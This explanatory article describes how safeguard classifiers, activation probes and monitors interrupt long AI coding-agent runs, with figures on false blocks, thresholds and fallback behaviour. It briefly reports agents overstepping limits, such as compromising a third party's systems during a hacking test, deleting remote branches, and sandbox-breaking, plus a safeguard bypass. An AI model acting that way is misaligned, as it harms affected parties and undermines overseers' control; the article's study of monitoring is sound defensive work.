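# Safeguard classifiers that interrupt long AI coding runs: false blocks, reliability and fallback options

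## What are safeguard classifiers, and why do they run during coding work?

A safeguard classifier is an automated detector that runs alongside an AI model. It checks users' requests and the model's output for signs of misuse, such as an attempted cyberattack, and can block whatever it flags. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that it had long used classifiers to stop its models from answering a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Few programmers would have encountered those classifiers. But in 2026, Anthropic and its rival OpenAI put cybersecurity classifiers on the models that programmers use to write software.

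In an agentic coding run, a model works through a task by itself in many steps, reading files, running commands and editing code, sometimes for hours. A classifier that fires during the run interrupts this work, which is sometimes harmless.

### One task, hundreds of requests

The model in a coding agent only produces text. An ordinary program called the harness sends text to the model, runs the commands that come back and collects the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

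Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The first prompt to the model contains the harness's instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the working folder and the user's request. The model replies with a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds the command and the file's text to the prompt, and sends the updated prompt to the model, which then produces its next command based on the file's text. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no command.

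Codex does not rely on the server to store earlier requests, so each new request repeats the history so far, beginning with the previous prompt and adding to it. When the text nears the limit of what the model can process at once (the context window), the harness replaces the history with a shorter version and continues.

Anthropic's documentation for its agent software describes the same loop and gives examples of its length. A question about which files a folder holds takes two or three passes. Restructuring the login code and updating its tests can take dozens of tool calls (commands the model asks the harness to run). Bolin mentions hundreds of tool calls before the agent hands control back to the user, and the longest runs go well past that. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, reports that US government testers saw the model still making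 progress on hard security problems after tens of hours and 50 million or more tokens (the word fragments that models process).

Checking every request means hundreds or thousands of checks on one coding task. The user never typed most of the text being checked, which includes source files, error messages and command output. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a report on Claude Opus 5, notes that the cyber checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, and that any of it can trigger them.

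### Three things that resemble a classifier block

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as smaller AI systems that run during an interaction and stop the main model from responding when they detect a potentially harmful task or output. When they block Fable 5, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the request instead. This is called a fallback, and the user gets a notice when it happens.

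A classifier's block is different from a refusal, which the main model writes itself because it was trained to turn down some requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse help with stealing credentials or making malware, and also ran a separate monitor over prompts, tool calls and answers. A company can retrain a classifier, or lift it for selected customers, without changing the main model. Users have little reason to notice the difference, and they often mistake a block for a refusal. Anthropic writes that users experience an overcautious classifier as a model refusing reasonable requests.

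Permission checks address a different problem, which is that an agent may be about to do something its user never asked for. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and stop paying close attention to them over time. In auto mode, a classifier makes these decisions instead. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. Auto mode would deny this command, even though it isn't a cyberattack, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

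When auto mode denies a command, the agent receives the denial and the reason for it as the command's result, and can look for a safer way. The harness stops the model and turns to the user only after three denials in a row or twenty in total.

A permission check and a safeguard classifier can give different results for the same command. If an administrator tells an agent to break into a test copy of her own server, she has authorised the attack, so a permission check will probably allow it, but a safeguard classifier for cybersecurity may well block it.

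OpenAI added another kind of check with its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) separates two ways in which a model with strong hacking skills could do damage: a malicious person could use it, or it could take unauthorised actions with no malicious person involved. The second had a recent precedent, in which agents running a test of hacking skill compromised the systems of a third party, the AI company Hugging Face. Safeguard classifiers deal with malicious users, while OpenAI uses a monitor to guard against unauthorised actions. The monitor checks the model's reasoning and commands, and can pause or stop a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the monitor covers all of Astra's tool-using work for customers.

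OpenAI warned before the launch that its checks for misuse and for unauthorised behaviour would both sometimes affect legitimate work, including long agent runs and tasks with no direct link to cybersecurity. Readers cannot tell from a complaint alone which check interrupted an Astra run.

### True and false positives

In the language of classifiers a "positive" is an alarm, right or wrong. That gives four possible outcomes:

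| | The classifier blocks | The classifier does not block |
|---|---|---|
| **The request is misuse** | True positive: the misuse stops | False negative: the misuse goes ahead |
| **The request is harmless** | False positive, or false block: honest work stops | True negative: honest work goes ahead |

Classifiers commonly produce a score, and the company picks a threshold above which the classifier blocks. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work. OpenAI set the threshold of one detector for GPT-5.3-Codex to catch at least 90% of text related to cybersecurity. The company acknowledged that its safeguards, which prioritize catching danger, would sometimes block low-risk use by accident.

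Auto mode offers unusually clear figures on this trade, although there the difference comes from a second round of reasoning and not from a change of threshold. Its fast first filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and missed 6.6% of dangerous actions in a set of 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped. A slower second look at whatever the filter flagged cut the false positives to 0.4%. The misses rose to 17%. (With only 52 cases the miss rates are rough, but the direction is what one would expect.)

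Cybersecurity work is harder to sort than the table suggests because much of it is dual use, meaning that it serves both defenders and attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the prompt "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a user who wants to patch the flaws or from one who wants to exploit them.

Anthropic, in a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, sorts requests into four categories:

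- **Prohibited use** covers things like ransomware and other malware.
- **High-risk dual use** includes penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weak points) and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw.
- **Low-risk dual use** includes finding flaws that other models or tools can already find.
- **Benign use** includes debugging, secure coding, general system administration and fixing known vulnerabilities.

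Anthropic wants its classifiers to block the first two categories and allow the last. It expects many low-risk requests to pass, but still blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin, even though they are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful requests get through.

By that list, a block on ordinary debugging is a false positive, and Anthropic says so too. A block on a penetration tester with a signed contract is harder to classify. The table counts it as false because her work is harmless, but the classifier did what Anthropic intended. The company plans to block such work on Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be acting in good faith. A company's own count of false positives could easily omit blocks like this one.

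### How the checks reached ordinary programmers

The skills needed to write programs overlap heavily with those needed to break into them. According to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, finding vulnerabilities involves running many commands and going back and forth between tools over a long stretch, which also describes long coding runs. When the model came out, Goldman (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that the abilities that made it good at writing and testing code also raised the security concerns.

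OpenAI grades such dangers on an internal scale, the Preparedness Framework. A model at the "High" level for cybersecurity removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations at scale. OpenAI placed GPT-5.2-Codex below that level, but planned its release with stronger successors in mind. The next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first that the company treated as High.

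The evidence for that step was mixed. The new model did no better than the old one on a set of professional hacking puzzles, and its score on a test with real flaws in web applications rose only from 87% to 90%. It improved clearly in simulated networks, where it had to plan and carry out a whole attack. It succeeded in 80% of 15 scenarios, compared with 53% for the old model. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive proof of High capability but could no longer rule it out, so it attached the classifiers as a precaution.

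For Codex users, this meant that suspicious-looking traffic went to an older model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for those users, warned from the start that the detectors might occasionally flag legitimate activity or work unrelated to security. Users could regain the stronger model by verifying their identity through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, a form of verified access, in which a company loosens its safeguards for users it has vetted. The early checks mostly applied at the account level, and OpenAI planned to check single requests instead in most cases.

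Anthropic arrived at the same approach differently. Its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had no cyber safeguards that blocked anything. In April 2026, the company gave a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of security teams and makers of critical software, under the name Project Glasswing. This kept most attackers from using the model to hack, but nobody else outside the group could use it for programming either.

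On June 9, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Claude Mythos 5 had the cyber safeguards lifted. It went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic knew that Fable's classifiers would stop a good deal of harmless work, and later wrote that it accepted this to make the model's other capabilities widely available.

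Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models, after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic suspended the models for all users. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with an additional classifier, which Anthropic said would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. By September, these interruptions had become a commercial problem. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Anthropic promised fewer of them with its releases that month.

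As of December 2026, the pairing continues with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research. Opus 4.8 takes over the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 takes over the biology ones.

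Because the two versions share a model, comparing them isolates the effect of the safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research by agents. The company attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The loss is small, but a science benchmark reveals little about how the safeguards affect someone building an operating system from source.

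OpenAI's current line is Astra. GPT-6 Astra, from September, was the first model the company placed at "Critical", the level above High, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). Google's competing model is Gemini 4 Carbon. The restrictions aren't limited to each company's strongest model. Security teams also have to apply for the advanced cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, two of Anthropic's other models.

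## How does a classifier decide to block a request?

Whether harmless work stays below a classifier's threshold depends largely on which text goes into the score and which examples the classifier learned from.

### From request to block

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Fable 5.2 to update an old library in a web application. The agent opens the project's files, searches the web for release notes and finds a security bulletin about a flaw that the update fixes. The next request to the model includes all of that text, so the bulletin can trigger a block even if the programmer has never seen it. Material from connectors (links to outside services) can trigger a block in the same way, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

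A block can come before or during the model's answer. If the incoming text scores too high, the model produces nothing. Otherwise the model starts to answer, and the scoring continues on the output as it appears. A high score at this point causes a mid-stream block, which leaves a partial answer.

What happens after a block depends on the kind of misuse the classifier detected. On the Fable models, blocked requests for help with biology or with building frontier language models go to Opus 5 instead. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses. Software that calls the model through Anthropic's API receives a response with a reason for stopping, unless its developer has set up a fallback.

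Each new request resends the conversation history, which usually still contains the text that caused the block, so a user who switches back to Fable may trigger the classifier again without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic warns users about this.

### Training on a written list of rules

The classifiers are usually small language models trained on labelled examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the method that Anthropic still builds on. They wanted to keep chatbots from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and in particular to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on nearly every forbidden question in a field.

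The method starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to forbid and what to allow. For chemical weapons, it forbids content such as how to acquire and purify restricted chemicals, but allows content such as high-school chemistry and lists of common medications. A language model without safety training writes questions covering both categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers create more examples by translating and rephrasing these and adding known jailbreak techniques. They then add a large pool of ordinary harmless queries and train the classifier to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

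The list of allowed content strongly affects false blocks. A classifier trained only on weapons questions and small talk could do well in training by flagging all chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found it essential to spell out the permitted categories. In August 2026, Anthropic also rewrote the constitution for Fable 5's biology classifier to specify in detail which benign uses are allowed, then produced new training data and retrained the classifier (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

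The 2025 system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. At every token, the answer classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer as soon as an estimate passed the threshold. Stopping is irreversible, so the researchers trained this classifier increasingly on its highest estimate so far, which doesn't fall when later estimates are lower.

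The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. One limit was an increase of 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Another was an increase of 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious.

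The limits mattered because an early prototype had been designed mainly for robustness. Outside testers attacked it for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, but it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

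The 0.38 figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a later summary, treats these as refusals of harmless queries. That is a reasonable approximation because so few people ask a chatbot about chemical weapons. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, as expected, since legitimate chemistry work can resemble the prohibited kind. The tests also used a chatbot and preset questions, a very different setting from a coding agent that works for hours, and Sharma and colleagues left open how well the method would work elsewhere.

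### A cheap check, then a stronger one

Anthropic's next version addressed both the compute needed to run the classifiers and a weakness in their design. Some answers look harmless alone but are harmful in light of the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "exchange classifier" that addresses this by scoring the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The exchange classifier withstood attacks better than the earlier pair of classifiers but used 50% more compute.

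They reduced the computation needed by using a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. Because an alarm from the first stage doesn't block anything by itself, the company can make that stage very sensitive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on similar safeguards for Google's models, traces the idea to 2001 work by Viola and Jones on detecting objects in images, where a lightweight first layer quickly rejected the vast majority of examples that didn't contain the object.

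In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that works on the main model's internal calculations. The second stage is a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The researchers ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries, which would mean five blocks per 10,000 queries.

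Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

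The paper sets its 0.05% against the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look like a factor of more than seven. But the older figure came from a different classifier on a different sample. In the side-by-side comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The final design also refused slightly more traffic than the cascade of two language models. Its big gains are in cost and in resistance to attack. (The last column rests on few events: testers found only one serious weakness in the final design, after about 198,000 attempts.)

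These rates don't apply directly to programming, because the classifiers in the paper detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That rarely comes up in programming, where dual-use security work is far more common.

### Classifiers that use the model's internal activations

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it needs in order to produce the next token. A probe reuses them. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

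p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The total before σ is applied is called a logit. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion. The probe needs little enough computation that a company can run it on every token.

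When a probe runs during an answer, one odd token can produce a high score by chance, and a single flag would end the whole answer. The researchers therefore averaged the logits over 16 tokens in training, so that only a sustained signal counts.

The other difficulty is that labels apply to whole exchanges, so one that starts harmlessly and turns harmful is labelled "harmful" throughout. If an equal number of harmless exchanges start the same way, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for the harmless opening. The researchers changed the training so that the tokens with the highest scores count most. The probe can then give the opening a low score without a penalty, but it receives a large penalty for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange.

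When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score combines both stages:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

In an invented example, the probe gives a logit of 2 (a probability of 88%) and the second classifier gives −3 (about 5%). The final logit is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a probability of about 44%. The second classifier lowers the score considerably but doesn't override the probe, so whether the system blocks the request still depends on the threshold. This matters for harmless work because the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did.

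Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards follow this design. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a probe screens all traffic, and the system then combines the probe's result with that of a trained language model to decide whether to block a request. Anthropic started from a set of harmful cybersecurity exchanges, added imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most, and gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because they make widespread abuse possible. The chatbot research had used much shorter text, and it cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens when comparing probes with other classifiers.

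A run can be well under way before a classifier blocks it, even when its purpose was clear from the start. In ExploitBench, a test reported in the system card, a model has up to 300 turns to build a working exploit for a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. That is close to complete coverage of a task that Anthropic wants to block.

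OpenAI added activation classifiers in July 2026 to Sol and Terra, the two stronger models in its GPT-5.6 family. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), if the activations suggest that the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content. If that check confirms the harm, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, the answer resumes. A false alarm from the activation classifier alone therefore only delays the answer. OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

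OpenAI also scans all GPT-5.6 conversations in two tiers. In the first, fast classifiers check only whether the content concerns cybersecurity or biology. If any of them flags the content, it goes to the second tier, a "safety reasoner" model trained to match the content against OpenAI's list of threats and block high-risk answers. A conversation about security can therefore reach the second tier, but its topic alone should not get it blocked.

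On deliberately difficult test sets, the combined system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI built the two sets separately, so the gap may partly reflect the choice of examples. Still, it is consistent with the general view that cybersecurity misuse is harder to separate from legitimate work. Neither catch rate indicates how often the system blocked legitimate requests.

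### What the cybersecurity classifiers should block

The table gives further examples from Anthropic for its four categories of cybersecurity work, with the intended treatment on Fable 5:

| Category | Examples | What the classifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Sabotaging power or water systems; evading antivirus software; moving stolen data out of a network | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Gaining higher privileges on a system; breaking out of a container; finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
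| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Installing patches; configuring firewalls; analysing logs; taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow it; a block is probably a false positive |

Anthropic classifies a technique by whether it helps attackers or defenders more. It prohibits some techniques that defenders regularly use, including evasion and moving data out of a network, because it judges that attackers gain far more from them. It treats taking malware apart as benign, even though the files are dangerous, because the work mainly helps defenders.

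High-risk dual-use requests are harder to classify because, by Anthropic's description, the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who does the work and with what authorisation. A user may claim permission in the request, but a classifier can't check the claim, and blocking the whole category avoids the need to.

Searching for vulnerabilities falls into one of two categories, depending on whether other models or tools could find the same flaw. This is difficult to judge from the wording of a request, and the answer can change whenever a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic later adopted a simpler rule. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that all users may search source code for vulnerabilities, but the classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs. Attackers often lack the source code, so searching a compiled program is more commonly an offensive technique.

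### The threshold and the safety margin

Even with clear categories, a classifier gives some harmless requests higher scores than some harmful ones. Here are seven invented requests with invented scores, and the outcome at three possible thresholds:

| Request | In truth | Score | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | Harmless | 0.02 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
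| Write tests for a calendar | Harmless | 0.10 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tighten a server's login settings | Harmless | 0.35 | Allowed | Allowed | **False block** |
| Search a stranger's server for a way in | Misuse | 0.55 | **Missed** | Blocked | Blocked |
| Explain a crash caused by a memory error | Harmless | 0.62 | Allowed | **False block** | **False block** |
| Write a program that steals passwords | Misuse | 0.78 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
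| Write ransomware | Misuse | 0.97 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier makes no false blocks but misses one case of misuse. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches that case but also wrongly blocks the programmer with the memory error. No threshold gets all seven requests right, because the request about the memory error scores 0.62 and the request for a way into the server scores only 0.55. Avoiding both errors would require a classifier that scores the requests differently.

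In this table, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches no further misuse and blocks one more harmless request, but it can catch attacks that the table doesn't include. A company doesn't know in advance what every attack will score. If someone finds a way of asking for ransomware that scores only 0.4, a threshold of 0.3 will catch it and a threshold of 0.5 won't. The lower threshold also blocks harmless requests that score between 0.3 and 0.5, a band Anthropic calls the safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

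The actual margin may depend on more than a threshold. A company could also widen it by labelling more borderline examples as forbidden in the training data. Anthropic's diagram of the margin shows the boundary moving further into harmless territory but gives no scores.

Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. The underlying model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model at the time and all but the most skilled human experts, so each harmful request the classifiers missed could do more damage. Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It said that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

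A wide margin also limits the damage when someone gets past the classifier. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and with a wide margin that behaviour may be something fairly harmless that the company had blocked out of caution. Anthropic places the Amazon researchers' bypass of June 2026 in this group. The bypass led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. That is good evidence that this bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have, but weaker evidence that the margin would limit the damage from the next bypass.

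OpenAI also chose to start cautiously. Its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful" cybersecurity activity than those for its previous models, and OpenAI acknowledges that this can create friction for benign users. Two programmers could also get different results from the same request to GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI trained the model to refuse a broader range of risky requests from accounts it considers higher risk and gave its monitoring systems more context on those users.

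## What happens to a long run when a classifier fires?

Suppose a company runs the earlier example's agent, which is updating an old library in a web application, overnight with its own harness on Anthropic's API. By the 180th request, the agent has installed the new version, rewritten about half of the code that depends on it and opened a security bulletin. The classifier then scores the next request above its threshold, and whether the run continues depends mostly on how the company wrote its harness.

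### A block that looks like a success

Web services answer each request with a status code. Codes in the 400s and 500s signal an error, and 200 signals success. A block on Anthropic's API comes back with code 200, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, and only the fields inside the response distinguish it from a finished answer:

| | Finished answer | Blocked request |
|---|---|---|
| Status code | 200 | 200 |
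| Reason for stopping | "end_turn" | "refusal" |
| Content | The model's message | Nothing, or part of an answer |
| Details | None | Usually a category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation |

A reply without a command normally ends the task, so a harness that checks only for errors can treat a block as the end of the task. In the morning, the company would find the task marked complete and an application that only half uses the new library. Batch requests carry the same risk, because a blocked item returns the result "succeeded". Monitoring based on error rates also misses these blocks, and Anthropic advises developers to count refusals separately.

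The API gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping whether a classifier blocked the request or the model itself declined, according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide that Anthropic published on the model's launch day. Developers have to look at the category to tell which classifier fired. There are currently five categories: cybersecurity, biology, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other breaches of Anthropic's usage policy. Some refusals fit none of these and arrive without a category or an explanation, so developers can't tell why the run stopped.

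### Half a command

If the block comes before the answer, the project's files stay as the last command left them. In the example, the new library is in place with half of the old code still around it. This is an awkward place to stop, but the harness has an exact record of which commands ran.

A mid-stream block is messier. Many harnesses receive an answer piece by piece, and by the time of the block they may already hold some reasoning, a sentence of explanation and the beginning of a command. Commands arrive in JSON, a text format in which every bracket and quotation mark has to close. A block could leave the harness with this:

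`{"command": "rm -rf build/`

If a command to delete one temporary folder inside "build" is cut off partway, a harness that repairs the fragment by adding the characters needed to make it valid JSON could delete the whole "build" folder. More likely, the harness would fail to read the fragment, since, as Bricken and colleagues warn, a truncated command is not valid JSON. The harness may then crash if nobody planned for that failure. Anthropic advises treating any partial output as incomplete and discarding it.

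With a fallback in place, a weaker model takes over. If the harness asked for a streamed answer, the weaker model continues from the text that has already appeared, but it doesn't get the half-written command or the unfinished reasoning. If the harness asked for the whole answer at once, the API leaves out the partial output and the weaker model starts the answer over.

The weaker model also doesn't receive the reasoning from earlier in the run. A harness normally sends a model's past reasoning back with the rest of the history, but the Opus models can't read reasoning written by Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, so Anthropic drops it from the request. In the example, Opus would receive the record of which files Fable changed and what the tests printed, but not Fable's reasons for leaving certain files for later, unless they appeared in an ordinary message.

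### Why the next request fails too

Software that calls a web service often retries after a failure, which works when the server was overloaded. Retrying usually doesn't work after a block, because the harness resends the history with the security bulletin still in it. Bricken and colleagues warn that resubmitting the request to the same model triggers the block again.

A new instruction doesn't solve the problem either. If someone at the company types "leave the library and finish the tests", the harness sends the earlier bulletin again along with those words. So one document can end a session on the stronger model, even though the agent needed that document only briefly and the rest of the work is unrelated to security. Each failed attempt also counts against the company's rate limit, the cap on how much it may send in a given time.

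The text that causes the block can also come from the harness. Some developers ask the model to write out its reasoning before each command, for example in a field called "reasoning". This can trigger the classifier against extracting the model's hidden reasoning. The instruction may be in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) or in a tool description, so it is sent with every request, including the first. Since this category has no fallback, Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt.

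For the other kinds of block, Anthropic usually handles repeated blocks by keeping the conversation on the weaker model. Its API can do this automatically. After a fallback, it stores a fingerprint of the conversation so far and the name of the model that answered, then sends later requests straight to that model. This avoids an attempt on Fable that would predictably fail.

Anthropic keeps this record for about an hour and doesn't guarantee that the API will always follow it, so developers have to be ready for the API to try the stronger model again at any time. A run of six or seven hours could switch models more than once. For example, the old bulletin could trigger a block on Fable and Opus would take over, but the API could later try Fable again with the bulletin still in the history.

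### Why only one sub-agent changes models

Many coding agents divide a large task among sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model with their own instructions and history. In the example, the main agent might have one sub-agent rewriting code, another writing tests, and a third reading release notes and security bulletins. The third is most likely to set off the classifier.

When that happens, only the third sub-agent moves to the weaker model, and work on the code and the tests continues on Fable. Bricken and colleagues describe this behaviour for applications built on the API and for Claude Code. The other sub-agents are unaffected because the classifier scores a single request, each sub-agent sends its own requests, and only one sub-agent's history contains the bulletin.

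The separation isn't complete, because a sub-agent eventually reports back to the main agent. If its report reproduces much of the bulletin, that text enters the main agent's history and could trigger a second block. Anthropic warns developers that one turn can produce several refusals, for example from an agent and its sub-agents, so a harness that allows only one retry per turn may run out of retries.

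A sub-agent can lack a fallback even when the main agent has one. A fallback setting applies to one request and doesn't carry over to model calls that a tool makes while it runs, which is how some harnesses start their sub-agents. A sub-agent without a fallback stops when a classifier fires. If the harness then treats the empty response as a finished report, the main agent continues without information it was supposed to have.

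### What users see in each product

A person who uses a finished product doesn't have to interpret response fields. The product decides whether to switch models, ask the user or stop:

| Product | What fired | What happens to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude apps and Claude Code, with a Fable model | Misuse classifier | Switches to an Opus model for most categories; pauses if the user has turned switching off |
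| Anthropic's API | Misuse classifier | Stops, unless the developer has set up a fallback |
| ChatGPT and Codex, with GPT-6 Astra | Monitor for unauthorised actions | Pauses, and the user may be able to review the action and continue; in some cases the chat ends |
| OpenAI's API, with GPT-6 Astra | Monitor for unauthorised actions | Stops, and the conversation can't resume |
| Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra | Misuse classifier | Waits for a further check, then continues or withholds the answer |
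| OpenAI's API, with models rated High or Critical for cybersecurity | Misuse classifier | Returns an error; the customer may lose access to the model for a time |

In the Claude products, switching is on by default, and a label on each response shows which model wrote it. After a switch, the model menu stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. If switching is off, the user can edit the message and try Fable again, or manually send the same message to a weaker model.

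If a user leaves switching on, an overnight run may finish by morning, with Opus doing everything after the block. Turning switching off keeps Opus, the weaker model, from working on the code, but the user may wake to find that the run stopped ten minutes after they went to bed. Even with switching on, the run can halt, because Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

### OpenAI's pause comes from a different system

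According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, ChatGPT and Codex may ask users to review an action that Astra's safeguards have flagged. OpenAI ties this review to its monitor for unauthorised model behaviour, rather than to a misuse classifier.

The monitor mainly checks for reading or sending sensitive data and making destructive changes. If it pauses a task, the user can open "Review findings" and compare the explanation with the agent's recent actions. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises users to leave the task stopped if they can't tell whether it is safe to continue. If they are satisfied that it is, they can let the agent continue, provided the product offers that choice. The monitor stays active and may pause the task again.

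This choice isn't available on mobile devices or to customers whose contracts stop OpenAI from retaining their data. In these cases, OpenAI can't show a detailed explanation, the chat ends for good, and the user can only inspect the work the agent has already done.

On the API, an intervention by the monitor is hard to mistake for success. If the monitor blocks a request before the answer begins, the API returns a 403 error with the code "misalignment_policy_violation". OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers to stop sending further actions for that conversation and not to retry automatically, and there is no general way to resume.

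The monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each command in advance, unlike a permission check such as Claude Code's auto mode, which decides before the command runs. An agent might delete a database table and start its next step before the monitor flags a problem. Stopping the conversation doesn't restore the table, so the person who reviews a stopped run has to check what happened to the files and data, even if the flag was a mistake.

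To stop an API conversation automatically, OpenAI must recognise that a new request continues an old one. It can do this only when the developer uses certain features of its newer interface, the Responses API, such as compaction, in which OpenAI shortens a history that has grown too long. Without these features, the monitor can still send alerts. The monitor doesn't cover the older Chat Completions interface at all. Long runs often need compaction, so they are among the runs most exposed to an automatic stop.

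### What OpenAI's misuse classifiers do

When OpenAI's misuse classifiers pause an answer from GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra in Codex, the user sees a message that the request needs additional safety checks. If the further check confirms the risk, the user sees "This content can't be shown".

The user may also get a button to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI stresses that this is optional and that Codex won't silently switch models through this control. That is reasonable for someone at the keyboard, but when an agent runs overnight, nobody is there to press the button.

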